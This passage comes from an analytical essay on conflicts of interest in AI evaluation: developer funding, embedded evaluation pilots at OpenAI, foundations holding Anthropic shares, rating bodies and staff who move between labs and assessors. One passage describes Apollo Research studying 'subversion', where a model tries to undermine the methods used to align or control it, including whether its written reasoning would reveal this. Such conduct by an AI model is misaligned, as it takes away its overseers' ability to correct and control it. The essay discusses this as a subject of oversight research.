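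Under its policy, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put any line of research off limits. It may accept payment for evaluations, but it must disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too. By November 3, 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations. The organisation itself holds no shares in AI developers. Nobody who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant, may evaluate its systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it must also disclose any funding from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either.

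These rules do not cap the share of revenue from developers or their staff. If Anthropic employees supplied 60% next year, Transluce would have to publish the figure but could keep the money. The policy also counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Proceeds from Anthropic shares donated a month after the donor left the company would not count, so 38% may understate how much of Transluce's money originally came from the two companies.

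The disclosure about competitors matters because Transluce is currently assessing OpenAI but has received about five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. These donations could make the assessment too harsh on OpenAI as well as too lenient.

### Support for policy think tanks

A company's general donation to a think tank is not tied to a particular report, and is most likely to affect the think tank's choice of subjects. A research director may avoid a proposal that would annoy a large donor. This effect is hard to detect because think tanks rarely disclose which papers they decided not to write.

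Donor lists at least show where the risk might lie. For 2025, GovAI thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and donors on two online giving platforms, and named no AI company. Its spending almost doubled that year to $11.9 million. GovAI has, however, advised frontier developers on their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set limits on acceptable risk. One of its researchers was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models.

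An organisation that advises both regulators and AI companies can tell regulators what is practical and companies what regulators will expect. This relationship, which would not appear on a list of donors, may also make the organisation hesitate to criticise a framework it helped to improve, or a company whose cooperation it needs for its next study.

### Free computing power and access

Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and many evaluators accept free credits or have the developer cover the cost. The size of this allowance affects how much they can test. With a small one, an evaluator may run each test only a few times, or drop the long tasks in which a rare failure is most likely to appear. It might miss a problem that an evaluator with a larger allowance would have found, even if nobody tried to hide it.

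Access gives a developer more control over an evaluator than credits do, because the evaluator can raise money elsewhere but can get an unreleased model only from its developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms Transluce accepted for six weeks inside the company, starting in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for further access.

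Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce told readers that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that developers use to align or control it. Apollo wanted to know whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

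Apollo is to publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may disclose how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms improve on those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which required OpenAI's approval before publication.

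Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report it. If it cannot find any records, it needs OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

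The rule has some justification, because employees may be mistaken or know only part of a story, and an evaluator should not publish gossip as fact. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control where there is the least written evidence, which is also where an evaluator most needs to talk to people. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not whether it was serious.

Apollo calls its right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency", and it soon had reason to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, in Apollo's view, OpenAI was not showing it enough to make the assessment credible. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI saw the job as covering only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive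 finding. OpenAI had said it would provide models, training records, monitoring information, computing resources and help from staff.

Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. It accepted the pilot anyway, but publicly criticised the terms. This was more in keeping with its commitment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations than accepting them quietly would have been. Its acceptance could also be seen as a sign of dependence, since an evaluator that refuses poor terms may get no access at all.

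### The argument from dependence on access

Apollo's experience bears on a general argument that even evaluators who take no money from developers have a reason not to offend them. Developers usually let an evaluator examine unreleased models for a few weeks or months, and they decide whether to renew that access. Meanwhile, the evaluator has hired specialists and attracted donors because of its access, so the developer never needs to make a threat. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem.

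The argument that access keeps evaluators quiet is strongest for small evaluators that work with one or two companies, and weaker for those that developers would find hard to replace. A company that publicly promised access and then dropped an evaluator for criticising it would look as if it had something to hide. Apollo complained while its pilot was still under way, which suggests that access does not always prevent criticism. But its complaint was about access, and an evaluator might speak more freely about that than about a disputed judgement on a model's safety, because other evaluators and much of the public will take its side on access.

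Dependence on a developer can also limit what an evaluator can find, even if the evaluator is willing to criticise the developer. If Apollo sees only part of one training run, it cannot say much about other runs. This can bias its findings even if nobody at Apollo is biased, but readers can allow for that if Apollo describes what it could not examine. It is harder for readers to allow for an evaluator's unspoken worry about next year's access. A developer could reduce that worry by agreeing to the length and scope of access in advance and giving up the right to end it because of an unfavourable report.

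### Refusing company money, and the case for taking it

Some assessors, such as METR, refuse any money from developers. Transluce declined payment for its OpenAI pilot, although its policy allowed payment. Refusing is simple to explain and leaves the evaluator with no fee it might fear losing. However, the evaluator still needs access from developers and usually has to rely more on philanthropists.

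Organisations that accept developers' money argue that good assessments are expensive. Epoch AI had to pay dozens of mathematicians to write and check problems at the limit of what experts can solve, and it credited OpenAI with providing technical expertise as well as funding. OpenAI makes a similar case for paying its assessors, saying that they need stable funding to keep up with the models. When an evaluator works for free, charitable donors also end up subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Epoch AI tries to avoid subsidising its partners by charging at least as much as industry consultants do, and it puts any profit mainly into its public research.

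Epoch also considers whether it will learn from a client, whether the work will become public and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. Editorial independence would not have prevented the trouble over FrontierMath. Epoch could publish whatever scores it found, but OpenAI owned the problems, had exclusive access to them and could keep its involvement secret. A company that gave its help for free could have asked for the same terms. If Epoch had insisted on announcing these terms in November 2024, OpenAI would have paid the same amount, but the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have judged the o3 score knowing what OpenAI had seen.

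## Funders who also own shares in developers

An assessor that takes nothing from a developer can still benefit from the developer's success through a common funder. This is a donor that supports the assessor and also has a financial or personal link to the developer. Typically, the donor buys shares in a young AI company, and the shares gain value as the company grows. The donor gives some of the shares, or the money from selling them, to a foundation. The foundation then has more to spend, and it gives some grants to organisations that assess the company.

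A foundation that keeps its shares in a developer loses money when bad news lowers their price, but if it sells them at once, its later budgets no longer depend on the company. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in one developer's shares, and gives away 5% of its assets each year, including $5 million to an evaluator. The evaluator publishes a damaging report on the developer, and the shares fall by a tenth. The foundation loses $500 million, and its yearly budget drops from $500 million to $475 million. If it cuts every grant by the same percentage, the evaluator loses $250,000 a year.

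An evaluator would be unlikely to hide a serious finding to save 5% of a grant, but it might well worry that a donor who has just lost $500 million will cancel the rest. The fall in the share price therefore matters less to the evaluator than what it believes the donor wants.

### What Good Ventures owns

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away much of their fortune through a private foundation called Good Ventures. According to the tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, Tuna is its president and Moskovitz its secretary and treasurer. In June 2024 the foundation had assets of $7.94 billion and had paid out $377 million for charitable purposes in the previous twelve months.

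Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates that he invested $20 million to $50 million in the company's first two funding rounds. It puts his stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic, worth $3 billion to $9 billion at the company's January 2026 valuation of $350 billion. It also reports that in 2025 he and Tuna moved $500 million of these shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which it does not name.

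Official documents do not yet confirm the details. ProPublica's data end in June 2024, before the reported transfer of shares to Good Ventures. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed an S-1, the prospectus that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. But according to the investment platform Allocations, the ownership table in an S-1 covers directors, officers and holders of at least 5%. If the wiki's estimate is right, Moskovitz's stake is too small to appear there.

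The present value of the transferred shares depends heavily on when they were worth $500 million. By June 2026, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). One page of the wiki dates the transfer to November 2025. If the $500 million reflected a company valuation of about $350 billion, the shares would have been worth roughly $1.4 billion by June. Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), dated the $500 million figure to early 2025 and calculated a value of more than $7.7 billion. His figure implies a starting valuation of about $63 billion. (Both calculations ignore the new shares that Anthropic has issued since.)

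Bass also wrote that these shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. If the foundation did receive them, and its other assets have not changed since June 2024, they would make up about 49% of its total assets using his figure, or 15% using the lower one. Even 15% would be a substantial financial interest in Anthropic.

### Who decides on the grants

Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had decided not to hire foundation staff at Good Ventures. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project, which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient researches causes and recommends grants, and Good Ventures funds most of those grants. Tuna had always wanted other donors to use the research too, and in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors. But most of Coefficient's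 $7 billion has come from the couple's fortune, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Defenders can argue that this arrangement keeps Moskovitz's investments separate from decisions about individual grants. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate the applicants, and its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to list relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests at least once a year. Its lawyers may then tell other approvers about a conflict, require an independent reviewer or take someone off a grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

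These rules cover cases like that of Holden Karnofsky, a Coefficient co-founder who is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. The public summary of the policy has no equivalent rule for donors. Coefficient could exclude an employee with Anthropic shares from a decision about an evaluator, but it can hardly do the same with the foundation that pays for the grant.

Good Ventures has also limited what Coefficient can fund with its money. By early 2025 it had stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, and groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. It said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and it later became open to funding some of them again.

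*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's view that Moskovitz's growing concern for his own reputation had stifled Open Philanthropy. Habryka runs an organisation from a community that lost funding, so he also has a stake in the argument. The episode shows that the donor's preferences can affect whole categories of grant, even when someone else investigates the applicants. Nothing in it suggests that Moskovitz was protecting Anthropic.

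### How much money, and for whom

Published figures for Coefficient's support of AI safety seem to contradict one another. Longterm Wiki gives one common figure, $336 million, as the total for AI safety since 2017, or about 12% of Open Philanthropy's $2.8 billion in grants for all causes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in a newsletter about the AI industry, uses the figure in the same sense but later presents it as everything Coefficient has given to any cause since 2011. The second use must be wrong, because Good Ventures paid out more than that in the year to June 2024 alone.

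The $336 million figure is also out of date. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later put the running total for AI safety at more than $580 million. Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025 on a broader count, which includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and it expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. Its grants for technical safety research alone rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

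The rough estimates below cover five of the larger funders. Some money may be counted twice because these organisations also fund projects through one another.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Link to developers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Main donor invested in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
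| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Main donor invested in Anthropic |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invests for profit in its areas of interest |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of the five funders' giving in 2025 and will supply a little under three-fifths in 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts its share lower, at 30% to 40%, but that is a share of tracked funding from every kind of source. Coefficient is the largest funder on either measure and has published an appeal for more funders to enter the field.

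Heavy reliance on a few donors makes assessors' incomes unstable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its savings. Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million over the years, but Redwood's tax filing does not name the donors behind the fall in revenue, which may only reflect the timing of large grants. Even so, an organisation whose income varies this much has good reason to care what its main donor thinks.

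Few people make these grant decisions. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators. One applicant, whose request for $1 million Coefficient had turned down, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The applicant is not neutral, but the small number of grantmakers supports part of the complaint.

Good Ventures funds several policy organisations. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax data, lists $17.89 million to Georgetown University for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and $10.5 million to RAND, a large American research organisation, for general support. GrantExec labels these as 2024 grants, but the assets it gives for that year match ProPublica's figure for June 2023. Good Ventures therefore probably paid the grants between July 2022 and June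 2023, the period covered by Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*.

Coefficient also supports GovAI and is by far the largest donor to Epoch AI. The tie matters more for some of these organisations than for others. RAND has many other sources of income, including government contracts, so it could survive losing a grant of this size. CSET's policy reports usually affect Anthropic as one of several companies, while Epoch AI publishes scores that compare Anthropic's models directly with those of its competitors.

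The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reports that Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit. A grant does not rise in value with the recipient, so this one gave Open Philanthropy no financial reason to want OpenAI to do well later. Open Philanthropy might still want people to think the grant was wise.

### The charge against the "Anthropic Network"

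On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Bass published his criticism and called for Congress to investigate. He argued that Anthropic's rising value gives Good Ventures more to spend on evaluators and on organisations that warn about AI. In his account, the warnings create demand for regulation and more evaluation, and the evaluators cannot let Anthropic fail without losing their own funding. He called this a "self-amplifying feedback loop" and said METR was on Anthropic's payroll. His other main example was the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.

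Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a related accusation in the Washington Examiner. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms.

There is good evidence that Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, that Good Ventures is the main source of Coefficient's money, and that Coefficient dominates the funding of AI safety. Bass's account of how these facts affect people's behaviour is inference. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares is separate from the company, which cannot order it to stop a grant, so "payroll" is the wrong word for the funding of an evaluator that refuses developers' money.

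Bass also overstated what would happen if Anthropic failed. Good Ventures had almost $8 billion before the reported transfer, most of it from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and was already giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Losing its Anthropic shares might force it to scale back its plans, but it would still be able to fund the evaluators it supports now.

A common reply to such charges is that the shares belong to charity. This partly answers them, because Moskovitz and Tuna cannot spend the proceeds on themselves once they have given shares to a foundation. But Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest covers more than personal enrichment, and people who run a foundation usually want it to have more to give. The $500 million was also only part of Moskovitz's estimated stake, and he personally owns the shares he kept.

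In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answered a broader form of the accusation, that companies talk about extinction to promote their products or to win regulation that shuts out competitors. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. Alexander added that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies.

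This is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the fear of AI. It is less relevant to whether evaluators judge Anthropic fairly, because an evaluator could sincerely share that common fear and still be too lenient.

Other critics make almost the opposite complaint to Bass's. They expect money from Anthropic shares to favour technical research that companies find useful, and to leave groups that want to stop or slow AI development short of funds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* relays an argument that this can happen without anyone arranging it, because donors with similar jobs, friends and investments tend to choose similar recipients, and those recipients tend to be ones that can accept the industry.

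Both complaints could be right if the money favoured the message that AI is very dangerous and Anthropic is the company to trust with it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, is a counterexample. It received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In November 2026 it signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about. The center announced this in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, when bad publicity could cost investors the most.

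So a large grant did not silence the centre permanently. The example would be stronger if the centre had depended on Coefficient for half its income when it signed, because it is easier to offend a former donor than a current one. Groups whose views kept them from ever receiving a grant would also not appear among the critical grantees.

### Jaan Tallinn and SaferAI

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board. He also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on making it safe. He hesitated over Anthropic because an investment could look like approval, but he doubts that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. Other investors were ready to supply the money and might have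 spent their profits on something other than safety.

A critic told Tallinn that an investor who appears to endorse a company may find it harder to criticise it later. However, his fund's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, and strict versions of these policies could reduce the value of his Anthropic shares. The same critic thought the proposals were too complicated to put much pressure on companies, so they are weaker evidence of his independence than they might seem.

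The French ratings organisation SaferAI is the most useful case for testing whether Tallinn's investment affects the organisations he funds. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its primary funder, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board comments on technical projects, including its rating method. SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and Anthropic consistently comes first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI.

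The essay also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though these figures account for only two of the three reductions. A rater that simply wanted to please its funder would be unlikely to lower the score even once. A score of 1.7 out of 5 is also poor, and of little promotional use to Anthropic.

But Anthropic's place in the ranking may matter more to it than its grade. If SaferAI marked every company down by the same amount, Anthropic would still be first, and a customer or regulator choosing between developers would still prefer it. Readers would need to see the other companies' scores over the same period to tell whether the reductions are evidence against favouritism. The last reduction is also harder to interpret, since "the equivalent of" 1.7 suggests that the scale had changed.

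The Anthropic adviser could affect the ranking by recommending how to weight the criteria, without scoring any company. If the method gives a lot of credit for detailed written safety policies and little for limiting how fast a company develops new models, a company that writes long policies while moving quickly will do well. The adviser might recommend those weights in good faith, having spent years at a company where people think about safety in that way. This bias would not come from Tallinn's money, so replacing that money would not remove it.

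SaferAI publishes its method, so outsiders can check whether its ties to Anthropic affect the ranking. They could change the weights, or drop the criteria the adviser commented on, and see whether Anthropic still comes first. If it does under most reasonable choices, the ties probably do not explain its position. SaferAI could make this check easier by publishing the adviser's comments and stating its links to Anthropic beside the ranking. Anthropic may manage risk better than its rivals, in which case a rater with no ties to it would also rank it first.

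### The dispute over the UN panel

Shared funders have also caused problems for the United Nations. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. According to the United Nations, they come from universities, companies and civil society. They elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as their first co-chairs.

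Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel's published preliminary report did not establish how the panel secures or demonstrates its independence, which distinguishes it from the field's many interest groups. They noted that the panel had named its funders, including the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not published the amounts they gave or its members' interests.

Omidyar's organisation is also a small investor in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar Network committed $1.5 million to buy Anthropic shares from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The Ford Foundation committed $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. The three commitments made up less than 1% of the $884 million sale, and the stakes are tiny compared with Moskovitz's. The headline suggests that the buyers hoped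 for influence over how AI develops as well as a return. By Thompson's test of severity this looks like a minor conflict, but readers cannot judge it properly without knowing how much Omidyar gave the panel.

On September 25 the news site Byline Times published a more serious accusation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. This concession is important because the panel has "Independent" in its name, but it does not show that any donor changed the report.

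Part of the problem is that governments could not agree on detailed principles when they created the panel, so its founding resolution did not set out how it would make its rules of procedure, as the Council on Foreign Relations has pointed out. The UN-backed scientific panels on climate and biodiversity left those rules, including the ones on conflicts of interest, to a meeting of all their member states. The AI panel began work without an equivalent procedure, which made it harder to answer critics by showing that its members had followed a rule.

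### Giving pledges and the OpenAI Foundation

Defenders of Coefficient can currently say that most of its money came from Facebook. That will be harder to say if Anthropic's founders and employees give away as much as they have promised. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth an estimated $37.8 billion. At $965 billion, the pledges would be worth about $96 billion if the founders still owned the same proportion of the company. That is roughly a hundred times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

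Other employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match some of their donations. The founders have not named recipients, and their pledges are not legally binding. Much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. But Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth.

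Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* examines whether recipients of this money could face demands to return it, as grantees of FTX's charitable Future Fund did after FTX collapsed in 2022. Donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares should not carry that risk, even if the whole industry fails. But a fall in Anthropic's value would shrink future donations, so assessors that expand because they expect the pledged money could come to depend on the company's success much more than they do now.

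Donors could reduce this dependence by selling their shares early and giving the cash to a fund that other people control. Transformer reports that would-be buyers have struggled to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, because many expect the company to become more valuable. Waiting might produce more money for charity, but would prolong the donors' financial interest in what assessors say. Even a founder who had sold every share would still have a personal attachment to the company.

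The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie to a developer than any of these donors. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience, which covers AI model safety, biosecurity and computer security. The foundation had announced about $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes that year.

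The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI and helps oversee it, and a committee of the foundation's board is to receive Transluce's full report on the company. If the foundation began to fund evaluators of OpenAI's models, it would be paying for assessments of a company it partly owns and receiving confidential findings. Good Ventures could end its financial interest in Anthropic by selling its shares, but the OpenAI Foundation could not become an outside donor by doing the same, because it would still help oversee OpenAI.

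## Shared staff, board members and advisers

AI developers and the organisations that assess them share people as well as money. Some people move from one to the other (the "revolving door"), such as a researcher who leaves OpenAI and evaluates its models a few years later. Others hold posts at both at once (an "interlock"), such as a think-tank researcher who also sits on a developer's board. A former employee usually owes the old employer little except confidentiality, but someone with two posts has current duties to both organisations and may be unable to fulfil both. Family ties and friendships are different because they have no contract or term of office, and no employer can reasonably ask people to give them up.

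### How past and future jobs can affect a judgement

An evaluator's staff may hope to work for a developer. Developers pay far more than nonprofits and recruit from the same small field. That hope can influence their work even without a job offer, because they may expect a company to remember a harsh report. The pressure also affects people who have never worked for a developer, so a list of former employers does not reveal it. The hope of a job could also make some people stricter, if they think developers want to hire whoever finds the most faults.

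People who used to work for a developer may still feel loyal to it. They may like their former colleagues, or have helped to build an earlier version of the model they are testing. They may also have kept shares. If a former employee still owns $2 million of a developer's shares and her report lowers the price by 5%, she loses $100,000. She can remove that financial interest by selling the shares, but she may still feel loyal to her friends there. People who left on bad terms may instead be biased against the developer.

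Learned ways of thinking are harder to notice. Someone who spends five years on a developer's safety team learns which dangers to look for and which tests to trust. Much of this is expertise, which is why an evaluator would hire her. But if the team never worried about how a chatbot affects lonely users, she may not think to test for that.

People hoping for a job will probably be lenient towards companies that are hiring, while people loyal to a former employer will probably be lenient towards that company. Learned habits of thought will probably produce the same blind spots whichever company is under assessment. These biases need different remedies. A waiting period between jobs, such as the "cool off periods" in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may weaken the hope of a job but will not change learned habits of thought.

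### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI had legal agreements with some former employees that barred them from ever criticising the company. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from that year, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign these agreements, and to keep them secret, since at least 2017. It threatened to take back the shares of people who refused, or to stop them from selling, and those shares were often worth millions of dollars.

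The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. It named former employees who had taken senior roles at assessors, including Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, Jade Leung at Britain's AI institute and Paul Christiano at its American counterpart, but did not establish that any of them was still bound. Several others on the original list, including Geoffrey Irving, then the British institute's research director, replied that they had never signed. A commenter who had left in the early years said the threat to take back shares applied only to people who left after 2019, because the original nonprofit had no shares to give.

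OpenAI began releasing people from their non-disparagement agreements after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on them in May 2024. One commenter doubted that the agreements had constrained evaluators much in their official work, because they already avoid disparaging companies so as not to seem partisan. Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, had signed one and sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023. She thought other pressures were stronger. Confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee saw inside the company, and a developer can make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

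Her account is more useful than the contracts for judging the present, because a company can easily cancel a clause but the pressures she described would remain. The secrecy separately damaged independence in appearance, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they were obliged to be.

### What credit analysts did before changing jobs

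Better evidence about career moves comes from credit-rating agencies such as Moody's, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Analysts at these agencies often leave to work for the companies they rate or the banks that sell the securities they rate. Two studies of these moves reached apparently conflicting results.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia examined analysts who joined companies they had rated. A high rating from such an analyst does not by itself show bias, because the company may have deserved it, so they compared each rating with other agencies' ratings of the same company, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two agencies give a company the same grade, and a year later an analyst at one agency leaves to work for the company. If that agency's grade has by then risen half a step above the other's,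 the method attributes the half step to the analyst's move, because a real improvement in the company should have raised both grades.

Before they left, the analysts inflated the ratings they gave their future employers but not those they gave the other companies they covered, which suggests that general leniency was not the reason. Market measures of credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

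In *The Job Rating Game*, Elisabeth Kempf (2020) studied Moody's analysts who rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans between 2000 and 2009. She traced their later careers and compared their ratings with the securities' later performance. The analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Banks want skilled people, so the prospect of a bank job can give analysts a reason to rate accurately.

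Both results can be true, because an analyst could be unusually accurate in general and still favour the firm she was about to join. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia looked only at analysts' ratings of their future employers, while Kempf assessed a much wider range of analysts' work.

That combination would be worse in AI than in finance. A credit analyst may rate dozens of companies and join one of them. An AI evaluator tests models from a handful of developers, which are also the most likely future employers of its staff, so favours to a future employer could affect much of its work. The incentive to be accurate, which Kempf found among credit analysts, may also be weaker. Defaults eventually show which analysts were right, but nobody may know for years whether an evaluator was right to call a model safe. A developer therefore has less evidence of which evaluators are most accurate, and might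 hire the most agreeable ones instead.

### Careers that cross the field

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses Page Hedley's career as its main example of the revolving door. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then a research fellow at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, where he launched a forecasting platform. His directory entry on The Org (*Page Hedley*) lists him as co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute and its chief executive from December 2022 to July 2023, and as director of the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy from April 2024 to April 2025. He now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

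Bak-Coleman considers this path fairly typical of the Forum's twelve members, many of which employ people from AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism or groups those charities fund. He asks how the public would react if an organisation called "Cleaner Futures" had similar links to BP and Shell. His argument is about the structure rather than anyone's intentions, and he expects defenders to answer with stories of individuals who sold their shares or changed their minds.

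Hedley worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when it was still a nonprofit without shares. It would have been wrong to infer from this that he would be lenient towards OpenAI, because in April 2025 he helped organise an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. His year at Longview may be more relevant to his present job. A former grantmaker knows how funders make decisions and who makes them, which helps any organisation that needs grants but may also be a reason not to offend funders.

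Moves in the opposite direction can raise doubts about work already published. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left to start Mechanize with Ege Erdil, an Epoch colleague, and Matthew Barnett, who had already left Epoch, according to Fortune. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data intended to help AI systems automate all jobs, and its obvious customers are AI developers. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) described fears that the venture would tarnish Epoch's reputation, and quoted an Epoch director's sarcastic reply, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday".

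Three months earlier, Besiroglu had spoken for Epoch about its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI. The timing looks bad, but nobody has identified an Epoch result that the three founders distorted. Epoch's data on computing power and model performance are mostly public, so other researchers can check them. It is harder to separate the founders' views from their work at Epoch. People who think full automation is feasible and desirable may choose to study AI trends, and later start a company, for that reason. In that case their beliefs would have come before their commercial interest, and a rule about future employment would not have covered those beliefs.

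Staff move into government institutes too. Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, previously worked at OpenAI, and Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and became head of safety at the national institute in 2024. He is now a senior technical adviser there and has also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation since September 2026.

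### Holden Karnofsky: a grant, a board seat and a marriage

Holden Karnofsky has had revolving-door, board and family ties to AI developers. He led Open Philanthropy when it made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The partnership would give a funder worried about AI a say in how a leading developer was run.

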